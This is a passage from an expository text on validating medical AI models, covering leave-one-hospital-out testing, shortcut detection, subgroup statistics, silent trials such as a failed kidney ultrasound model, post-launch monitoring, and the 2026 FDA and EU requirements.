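A hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it can't repeat the training without one hospital's data. It can still compare subgroups, match patients and edit images, because these tests need only the model's outputs.

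### Leave-one-hospital-out validation

This method treats each hospital in the data in turn as if it were new. With six hospitals, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside all the patients of the first hospital, and remove from the training data anyone who also attended another of the six.
2. Build the model on the other five hospitals. This includes every choice that depends on the data, such as which features to keep, how long to train and where to put the cut-off.
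3. Run the model on the first hospital without changing the cut-off, and record its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC there.
4. Repeat the process for each of the other hospitals, which gives six models and six sets of results.
5. Train the final model on all six hospitals. The results describe how well this way of building a model works at an unfamiliar hospital, so they apply only approximately to the final model.

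The cut-off must stay fixed in step 3 because a new hospital may have no labelled patients to adjust it on. The developer should also calculate AUROC separately within each hospital, since pooling the scores would bring back the comparisons between hospitals that inflated the pneumonia results.

Suppose the six specificities are 90%, 88%, 86%, 84%, 82% and 74%. The mean is 84%, and the standard deviation, s, is 5.7 percentage points. With k hospitals, the 95% margin of error for the mean is

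t × s / √k

where t comes from a standard table and is 2.57 for six hospitals. The margin is 5.9 points, so a paper might report "84%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 90%". A hospital that is thinking of using the model could easily take this as the range to expect, but one of the six has already fallen below it. The range for the next hospital is wider:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

This gives 84 ± 15.7, or 68% to nearly 100%. The range is approximate, partly because the six models share most of their training data. It also assumes that the next hospital resembles the six as much as they resemble one another, which is doubtful if the six are all university hospitals and the next is a rural clinic. The developer should publish this range and all six results along with the mean.

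Chance also contributes to the spread. If each hospital had 400 healthy patients, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so most of the 5.7 points would reflect real differences between hospitals. With 40 healthy patients per hospital, chance alone would produce 5.8 points, and the hospitals might not differ at all.

Real results can vary as much as those in the example. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on pairs of large X-ray collections and tested them on a third. A network trained on images from Boston and Stanford had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out patients from those hospitals and 0.77 on NIH images. One trained on Boston and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out patients from those two sources but 0.69 on Stanford images. A network trained on Boston images alone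 had an AUROC of 0.73 on Stanford images, so adding the NIH images lowered performance.

### Estimating outside performance from shuffled data

A developer with data from only one hospital has nothing to hold back. For this situation, Ong Ly and colleagues propose an estimate that requires no external data:

1. Train the model in the usual way and measure its AUROC on held-back patients.
2. Shuffle the pixels of every image at random, with a new shuffle each time the network goes through the data. The result looks like noise to a radiologist, but it contains the same number of pixels of each brightness as before. For heart tracings, shuffle the points in time, and for text, the words and letters.
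3. Train the same type of network on the shuffled data and measure its AUROC on shuffled data from held-back patients.
4. Calculate the estimate:

Estimated external AUROC = normal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

If the shuffled data contain nothing useful, the shuffled AUROC is 0.5 and the estimate equals the normal AUROC. Any excess over 0.5 counts as the effect of a shortcut, and the formula subtracts it.

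They checked the estimate on eleven pairs of datasets. (Some estimates differ by 0.01 from what the rounded figures give.)

| Training data | Test data | Normal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Boston X-rays | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stanford X-rays | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
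| Stanford X-rays | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Boston and Stanford X-rays | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Boston and NIH X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | Another department | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | Another country | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
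| Discharge notes | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimate comes within 4% of the real result on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average. The mean absolute error over the eleven pairs is 0.046, compared with 0.167 for the uncorrected AUROC. This is a large improvement, though guessing 0.70 every time would have given a mean absolute error of only 0.056. Nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was the right guess. For the network trained at Stanford, the uncorrected AUROC was closer to the real result than the estimate was in both tests.

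The formula assumes that the information remaining after shuffling is useless at other hospitals. This was mostly true: networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUROC of 0.52 on shuffled external data, where 0.5 is chance. For heart tracings the AUROC was 0.60, so the formula had subtracted some performance that does carry over to other hospitals. One of the two diagnoses made from the tracings was thickened heart muscle, which can make the peaks taller, and shuffling preserves peak height.

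The method also assumes that shortcuts survive the shuffling. If a shortcut depends on shape or position, shuffling removes it along with the anatomy, and the estimate is too high. A developer can also inflate the estimate by carelessly training the network on shuffled images, because a low AUROC on those images looks like an absence of shortcuts. Even with careful training, the method may subtract too much, because the original network may have relied on the anatomy even where it could have used a shortcut such as brightness.

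The shuffled AUROC is probably more useful as a warning than as part of a forecast. If a network reaches 0.80 on scrambled X-rays, the dataset contains a shortcut that is easy to learn, however well the network performs on data from elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues still recommend testing on data from independent hospitals.

### How many patients a subgroup needs

Suppose a subgroup contains 40 healthy patients and the model leaves 36 of them unflagged. Specificity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of

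1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 9.3 percentage points

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 384 healthy patients. Sensitivity requires just as many ill patients, who are usually harder to find. If the developer compares two subgroups with 40 healthy patients each, the margin for the difference is 13 points. A finding of "no significant difference" between such groups is therefore compatible with a serious gap.

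Looking at many subgroups creates the opposite problem, because some will look worse than they are by chance. Suppose the true specificity is 90% in each of 20 separate subgroups of 40 healthy patients. Each subgroup has a 4% chance of a measured specificity of 80% or less, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 58%. A developer who looks for the worst subgroup will usually find one that seems at least 10 points worse than it is. If she measures that subgroup's specificity again on the patients she set aside, it will probably be about 90%.

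She can reduce this risk by naming a few subgroups in advance. She should also publish the numbers of ill and healthy patients beside each result, counting people rather than recordings.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

A gap between subgroups may mean that the model inferred an attribute such as race or age from the image and relied on it, but, as with the chest drains, the gap doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

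Networks can infer such attributes. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. The networks had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on external X-rays. The researchers tested whether other differences between the groups explained this, but body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole.

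This may not be true of every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions generalized to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The researchers attribute the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

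Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race. A network trained only for diagnosis may also encode race, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the network's internal representation. As with the attributes that G-AUDIT examines, this doesn't prove that the network uses race for its diagnoses.

Measuring how well a network encodes a patient's sex may not reveal how badly it performs in some groups. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs. In the first network's training set, 99.5% of the X-rays with fluid came from women and 99.5% of those without it came from men. In the second's, the sexes were balanced. A simple classifier recovered the patient's sex almost equally well from both networks, with an AUROC of 0.924 for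 the first and 0.909 for the second. On balanced test images, however, the first network was only 26% accurate in its worst group, and the second did much better.

### The shortcut test

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test for use directly. They change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether the performance gap changes with it. For age and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the procedure is:

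1. Build a network with one shared part and two outputs, one for effusion and one for age.
2. During training, multiply the age output's influence on the shared part by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five training runs each, which gave 125 networks.
3. Freeze the shared part of each network, train a simple age predictor on it and record the average error. The possible range ran from 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for guessing the average age every time.
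4. Measure the gap. Fit one logistic curve for how sensitivity changes with age and another for how the false-alarm rate does, and average the sizes of the two slopes. The result, called separation, is zero if neither rate rises or falls with age.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and separation across the networks.

If the gap tends to grow as the network encodes age more strongly, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. Age is legitimate evidence for many diseases, so Brown and colleagues call its use a shortcut only if it affects the gap without considerably improving performance.

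In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with a larger gap. The gap for heart size was measured slightly differently.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, with ill patients 11 years older on average | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, with ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
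| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion networks also confirm that encoding age is different from using it. Among networks that encoded age equally strongly (with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years), separation averaged 0.0016 when the ages in the training data were balanced and 0.0384, or 24 times as much, when they were not. Brown and colleagues describe 0.0384 as a 47% disparity per decade of life. The 47% is a change in odds, which would raise sensitivity from 80% to 85% over ten years and to 95% over forty.

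Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, because changing how strongly the network encoded age did not systematically change the gap in performance between age groups. But the correlation between the two was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. The p-values also reflect variation between training runs on one set of patients, so they are weak evidence of whether the result would hold for other patients.

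The test requires recorded attributes and enough computing power to train many networks. It can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups can make the result misleading, as in any comparison between groups.

### Searches that need no named cue

Slice discovery looks for groups of patients on whom a model does badly, even if nobody has recorded what those patients have in common. The clustering that revealed the chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays was an early example, and most methods follow similar steps, according to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024).

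*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applied the approach to chest X-rays and skin lesions. It consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. These gaps were larger than those between groups defined by recorded attributes. In the chest X-rays, the discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so checking only those attributes would have missed them. A follow-up on enlarged hearts, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), also reports significantly larger gaps than those between demographic groups.

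A method that searches for performance gaps should find somewhat larger ones. One discovered group contained 721 patients without the condition and 17 with it. The model's accuracy in this group was 5%, so it must have flagged about 95% or more of the patients without the condition. With that many patients, chance isn't a plausible explanation. But if the clusters come from the tested network's own representation, images in the same cluster tend to get similar scores, so the group may be little more than a collection of false alarms. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that discovered groups may also be hard to interpret clinically, and proposes tying them to features that people can understand.

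Slice discovery may also miss differences in how images were taken. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training makes networks insensitive to such differences, so clustering their representations may not reveal them. However, the pneumonia networks studied by Compton and colleagues retained almost all the information about which hospital each image came from, so such information often survives training. It may still not form a separate cluster if other differences between the images are larger.

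OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced, needs a recorded attribute, such as sex, but no description of how it appears in the image. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. OSCAR divides each image into regions and uses saliency maps to rank them by their influence on each network. It then takes the rankings from the tested network and the attribute network, removes whatever the balanced network's ranking explains, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the tested network differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that reveal the attribute.

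For sex and fluid around the lungs, the correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added men with fluid and women without it to the training data. However, the training set that gave the high values was extreme. A developer who can train a balanced network could also compare the two networks' worst-group accuracy directly.

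OSCAR adds a map of where the shortcut lies, but in X-rays the signs of a patient's sex were spread across the whole image. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

### Where the methods disagree

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combined more than 20 shortcut-detection methods in one software package, which also needs recorded attributes and examines only a network's representations. They compared 13 of the methods, first testing 12 on artificial data. Three of the 12 flagged a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated these false alarms.

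The methods agreed less on real chest X-rays. In a Boston collection, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from one network's representation with an F1 score of 0.99, but only six of the 13 methods flagged sex, so the rule that prevented false alarms in the artificial data would have missed it.

Simple classifiers found sex but not race, although several other methods flagged race. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the networks encode race in a more complicated form, which an audit based on simple classifiers would miss. The results of Gichoya and colleagues make this plausible, but the package's evidence for it is weak. Of the five methods that flagged most often, three always report a shortcut, and a fourth did so when each artificial case consisted of 512 numbers.

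Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. ShortKit-ML looks for encoding, which is information about an attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains. Brown and colleagues and Achara and colleagues found that encoding is a poor guide to whether a model uses the attribute. Cajas and colleagues accept that a detection doesn't prove that the model relies on the attribute, so a developer should treat a detection as a reason to run the shortcut test or a perturbation test.

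Delzer and Bender examined how detection and correction work together when data are scarce. In most of their experiments, they had 1,000 images for training and validation, and an irrelevant feature, such as the strength of a watermark, agreed with the label in up to 98% of cases. For detection they used SpRAy, which makes a heat map of what influenced the model in each image and clusters similar maps, so that a person can judge whether each cluster reflects a sound basis for the model's decisions. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups had very few images. This is a serious weakness because most of the correction methods they tested require a group label for each image.

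Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that worked most consistently in the comparison, doesn't need this information. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the true answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) got the best results by both balancing the training data and making the network store information about the disease and the irrelevant feature separately. The two studies have no correction method in common, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is better. Müller and Berens also found differences between the corrected networks' representations that classification metrics did not show.

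A developer who tries several corrections then has to choose between them, and small subgroups are again a problem. In the experiments with 1,000 images, the smallest subgroups had eight images for training and two for validation. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender conclude that having so few images makes the choice of model unreliable.

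## Hospital trials, monitoring and what the rules require

Testing on more stored cases would make the choice between corrected models more reliable, but it can't show how a model performs on the data a hospital produces day to day. Stored records often include values that arrived late or were corrected afterwards, and research teams often convert images to a single format. A model in use receives only the data available at the time, in whatever form they exist.

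In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, and the hospital stores its output without showing it to the people who treat them. Investigators later compare the output with what happened to the patients. The hospital learns how the model performs with its own equipment and mix of patients. It also collects outcomes that the model hasn't influenced, which becomes difficult once doctors act on the alerts.

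*DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live patient data than on stored data. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's research database weren't available to the live system when it made its predictions.

Prevalence can differ too. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, researchers silently ran a preliminary system on 375 chest X-ray exams in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within 96 hours after 10.1% of these exams, compared with 20.3% in the stored test set. For a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, this drop in prevalence alone would lower the positive predictive value from 50% to 31%.

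### A kidney model that flagged every image

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that testing on stored data had not revealed. The study used a neural network to predict from ultrasound images whether infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, would need surgery for an obstruction or recover without it. Such predictions could spare some infants invasive tests.

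The original dataset contained 1,643 kidney observations from 294 children, and the researchers tested the network on a random fifth of the observations. They treated repeated ultrasounds of one child as independent, so the same child may have appeared in both the training and test data. Because a missed obstruction is especially harmful, they set the cut-off to reach 90% sensitivity on validation data.

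From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual. A separate research team ran the network on the images from each visit, recorded its predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery.

| Test data | What the researchers changed | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original collection | Nothing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
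| First silent trial | Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Added the child's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Saved the images in the original file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial | Also retrained the network with data from the first trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the network flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not, so its accuracy was 26%. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that nearly every image received the same score.

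The researchers considered three explanations. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84. A test on stored images from another hospital could easily have missed this fault, since a research team might have converted those images to JPEG first.

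The AUROC overstates the recovery. At the fixed cut-off, specificity fell from 69% in the original test to 26% after the change of format, and rose to only 52% after retraining. In the second silent trial, 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed, so only about one flag in five was correct.

Kwong and colleagues also compared subgroups in the second trial. They write that specificity was above 50% in every group, but their results show 48% for swelling on the left side. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but girls had only six of the obstructed kidneys. Even if those six were independent, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

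Ordinary care still affects the outcomes in a silent trial, even though the model doesn't affect care. Kwong and colleagues used whether a surgeon operated as the label, and they acknowledge that this can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. A silent trial wouldn't have exposed the rule that asthma protects against pneumonia, because patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care. It can also miss a shortcut that works at the trial site. If the two-hospital rule ran silently at hospitals A and B, its pooled accuracy would again be 92.5%.

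### What to track after launch

A silent trial covers a limited period, so its results may not hold as the hospital changes. Cabitza and colleagues criticise most developers for treating accuracy as a stable property of a model, even though clinical practice, diagnostic criteria and laboratory technology evolve. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial on 1,052 admissions in which researchers calculated results monthly for six months. A hospital can keep calculating monthly results after it starts using the model.

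| What to track | Examples | When the hospital knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values, file formats, scanners, laboratory methods, patients' ages | Immediately |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged, distribution of scores | Immediately |
| Doctors' responses | Ignored alerts, tests and treatments ordered | Within hours or days |
| Performance | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, overall and in subgroups | After weeks, months or years |

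A model's outputs can reveal a serious fault before anyone knows the outcomes. In its original test, the kidney network flagged about 38% of kidneys. At that rate, the chance of ten flags in a row on unrelated kidneys is about 1 in 16,000, so a hospital that tracked only the share of kidneys flagged would have noticed the fault quickly.

For smaller changes, a hospital can set limits around the usual share, p, of n patients:

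p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model usually flags 10% of 500 patients a week, the limits are 6% and 14%, and a share outside them is a reason to investigate. A share within the limits is weak reassurance, because the model may be flagging about the usual number of patients but the wrong ones.

Measuring sensitivity or positive predictive value requires outcomes, which can take months to arrive. Positive and negative outcomes may also arrive at different speeds. Suppose a model flags 100 kidneys, of which 20 will eventually need surgery. After three months, surgeons have operated on ten, doctors have ruled out surgery for another ten, and the other 80 remain undecided. The positive predictive value among the known outcomes is 50%, although the final value will be 20%. To avoid this error, the hospital should give every patient the same follow-up time before calculating the figure.

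Doctors are more likely to test patients whom the model has flagged, so the hospital never learns whether some of the others were ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 60 of them along with 100 healthy patients. Doctors test everyone it flags but only a quarter of the others. They find 10 of the 40 ill patients whom the model missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 86% (60/70) when it is really 60%. Its specificity appears to be 67% (200/300) when it is 89%. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients would let the hospital correct both figures.

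A useful alert can also look like a false alarm when treatment prevents the predicted event, such as a heart attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert, and the model flags 80 of them and 90 others. If early treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80, only 40 flags will look correct in the records. Positive predictive value will appear to be 24% instead of 47%, and sensitivity 67% instead of 80%. The hospital could avoid this distortion by hiding alerts for a random share of patients, but those patients might then miss treatment that would have helped them.

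Hospitals also need to decide in advance when to switch a model off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends switching it off when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside predefined limits. In *From compute to care*, a team that introduced an early warning system at an academic hospital stresses the need for a plan to protect patients while a model is off. The team had found unexpected problems with its models and data during silent testing.

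### Should local validation replace external validation?

Researchers disagree about what evidence a model needs before hospitals use it. Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to require external validation on large independent datasets. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* would go further by making prospective external validation on diverse populations a condition of authorisation. It acknowledges that much of the data is proprietary or retrospective, and proposes phasing in the requirement. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, ask for independent external and prospective validation, and surveillance after launch.

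*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model can be useful at one hospital without working at others, and that researchers should try to understand when and why it works. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly.

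External validation can expose shortcuts such as those in the pneumonia and COVID-19 X-rays before any hospital buys the model. But a good result at one outside hospital may not hold at another, and external validation can't show how the model will perform after a later change of scanner or file format. The kidney network failed on new patients at its developers' own hospital.

Local validation can catch such changes, and it measures what a hospital most needs to know, which is how well the model works on its own patients. However, a model that relies on a shortcut can pass every year if local circumstances stay the same. For example, if a hospital uses one portable machine mainly for its sickest patients, a model that recognises the machine may do well until the machine is replaced.

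Small hospitals may also have too few cases to validate a model. To measure a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 138 ill patients. At 2% prevalence, that means following roughly 6,900 patients, and repeating this for each new round of validation.

Youssef and colleagues are right that an outside result can't replace a local test, but abandoning external validation goes too far, because the first hospitals to use a model would then have to discover faults that a test elsewhere could have revealed earlier. Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan was a local validation for Michigan and an external one for every other hospital. If more hospitals published their local results, others would have much of the external evidence they need.

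### What researchers are asked to report

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe where their data came from, how they split the data between development and evaluation, and how the two sets differ. They also report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups, and any variation between hospitals that they examined.

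PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, readers must consider whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model. Neither PROBAST+AI nor the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI is a law, and researchers can follow TRIPOD+AI completely while reporting a poor study.

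### Requirements in the United States

Companies generally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI-enabled medical devices. Over 90% of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers using this pathway must show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and they don't always need a prospective study to do so.

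In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices throughout their life. It recommends that manufacturers show how well their data represent the intended patients, keep test data independent of training data, analyse subgroups and describe any plans for monitoring. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising this guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Even final guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties (Mondaq, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

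The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on planned updates. A manufacturer can include a plan for future changes to a model in its application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This could let a company retrain a model when hospitals' data change, but the plan is optional.

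Some clinical software doesn't need FDA authorisation. US law excludes certain decision-support tools for health professionals from the definition of a device if they meet several conditions, one of which is that they don't analyse medical images. X-ray models therefore can't qualify for the exclusion, but some models that use health records may. The FDA updated its interpretation of the law in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the revised policy on wearables is likely to let more AI decision support reach users without FDA review.

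The agency is still collecting opinions on generative AI, which includes the vision-language models that answered questions without images. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August on how to evaluate and monitor such devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal for benchmark tests followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. That evidence could come from "shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial. The discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

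Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve it. Li and colleagues analysed 1,841 such reports about AI-enabled devices and found that the most common problem was an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result. Someone has to notice an error before it can be reported, so if a model and a radiologist both miss a collapsed lung, the harm may never be linked to the model.

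### Requirements in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment of them. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and use data that are representative enough for the intended purpose. They must also state the system's accuracy and monitor the system after launch. Hospitals that use such a system must monitor its operation and, where they control the input data, check that the data are suitable.

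None of these high-risk duties applies yet at the end of 2026, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The start date for stand-alone systems in listed fields moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing. Existing medical device law still applies.

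Taylor Wessing also reports that legislators did not adopt a proposal to move medical devices out of the section of the Act that makes them directly subject to these duties. However, the provisional deal of May 2026 included a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus*. The details were not yet available. Neither were the technical standards that will explain how to comply, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives their absence as a reason for the delay. The Act also has a grace period for systems on the market before the duties apply, so the duties may not cover some older models unless their design changes significantly.

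### Which failures the rules could expose

The table compares the rules with the failures in the earlier cases, on the assumption that companies and researchers follow them.

| Rule | Failure it could expose | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | A random split that puts one person's recordings in both training and test data | A shortcut in a study that reports everything correctly |
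| PROBAST+AI | A sepsis model that relies on orders placed after doctors suspect sepsis | Traces of a hospital in an image that no reader suspects |
| FDA draft guidance | Poor performance in a recorded subgroup, such as women or users of one scanner | Poor performance without a chest drain, if nobody recorded drains |
| FDA change plans | An update that fails the tests agreed in advance | A shortcut that was already in the authorised version |
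| FDA incident reports | A malfunction that staff notice | Patients whom the model and the doctor both miss |
| EU data duties, from August 2028 for devices | COVID-19 training data with children as the healthy patients | MSI as a substitute for BRAF mutations in representative data |
| EU monitoring duties, from August 2028 for devices | A sudden change after a hospital adopts a new file format | A harmful model whose accuracy rises because doctors follow it |

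### What authorised devices disclose

Buyers can look for some of these failures themselves if manufacturers publish enough detail. Li and colleagues used a language model to examine 1,227 public FDA summaries of AI-enabled devices authorised between 1995 and 2025. The share mentioning testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share mentioning prospective testing stayed around 10%.

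In 130 summaries that people had labelled, the language model identified 90% of the multi-site tests but also wrongly reported one in 15% of the other summaries. At those error rates, a measured share of 50% would correspond to a true share of about 47%, which is a small difference. But testing at several sites doesn't mean that those sites were absent from the training data, or that the manufacturer published separate results for each. The pneumonia model's AUROC of 0.931 also came from a test at more than one hospital.

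*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity, though the number of patients in a group doesn't show how well a device works for them. Of the devices, 16.7% had a plan for future changes.

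Published studies contain only slightly more detail. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 (14%) reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for a group defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity. These studies covered 52 products, and some products had far more studies than others, so 14% isn't the share of products with such evidence.

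*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan had separate results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) had results by equipment manufacturer. For one that detects lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE machines to 69% on Canon machines, and false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. No package insert included results by hospital.
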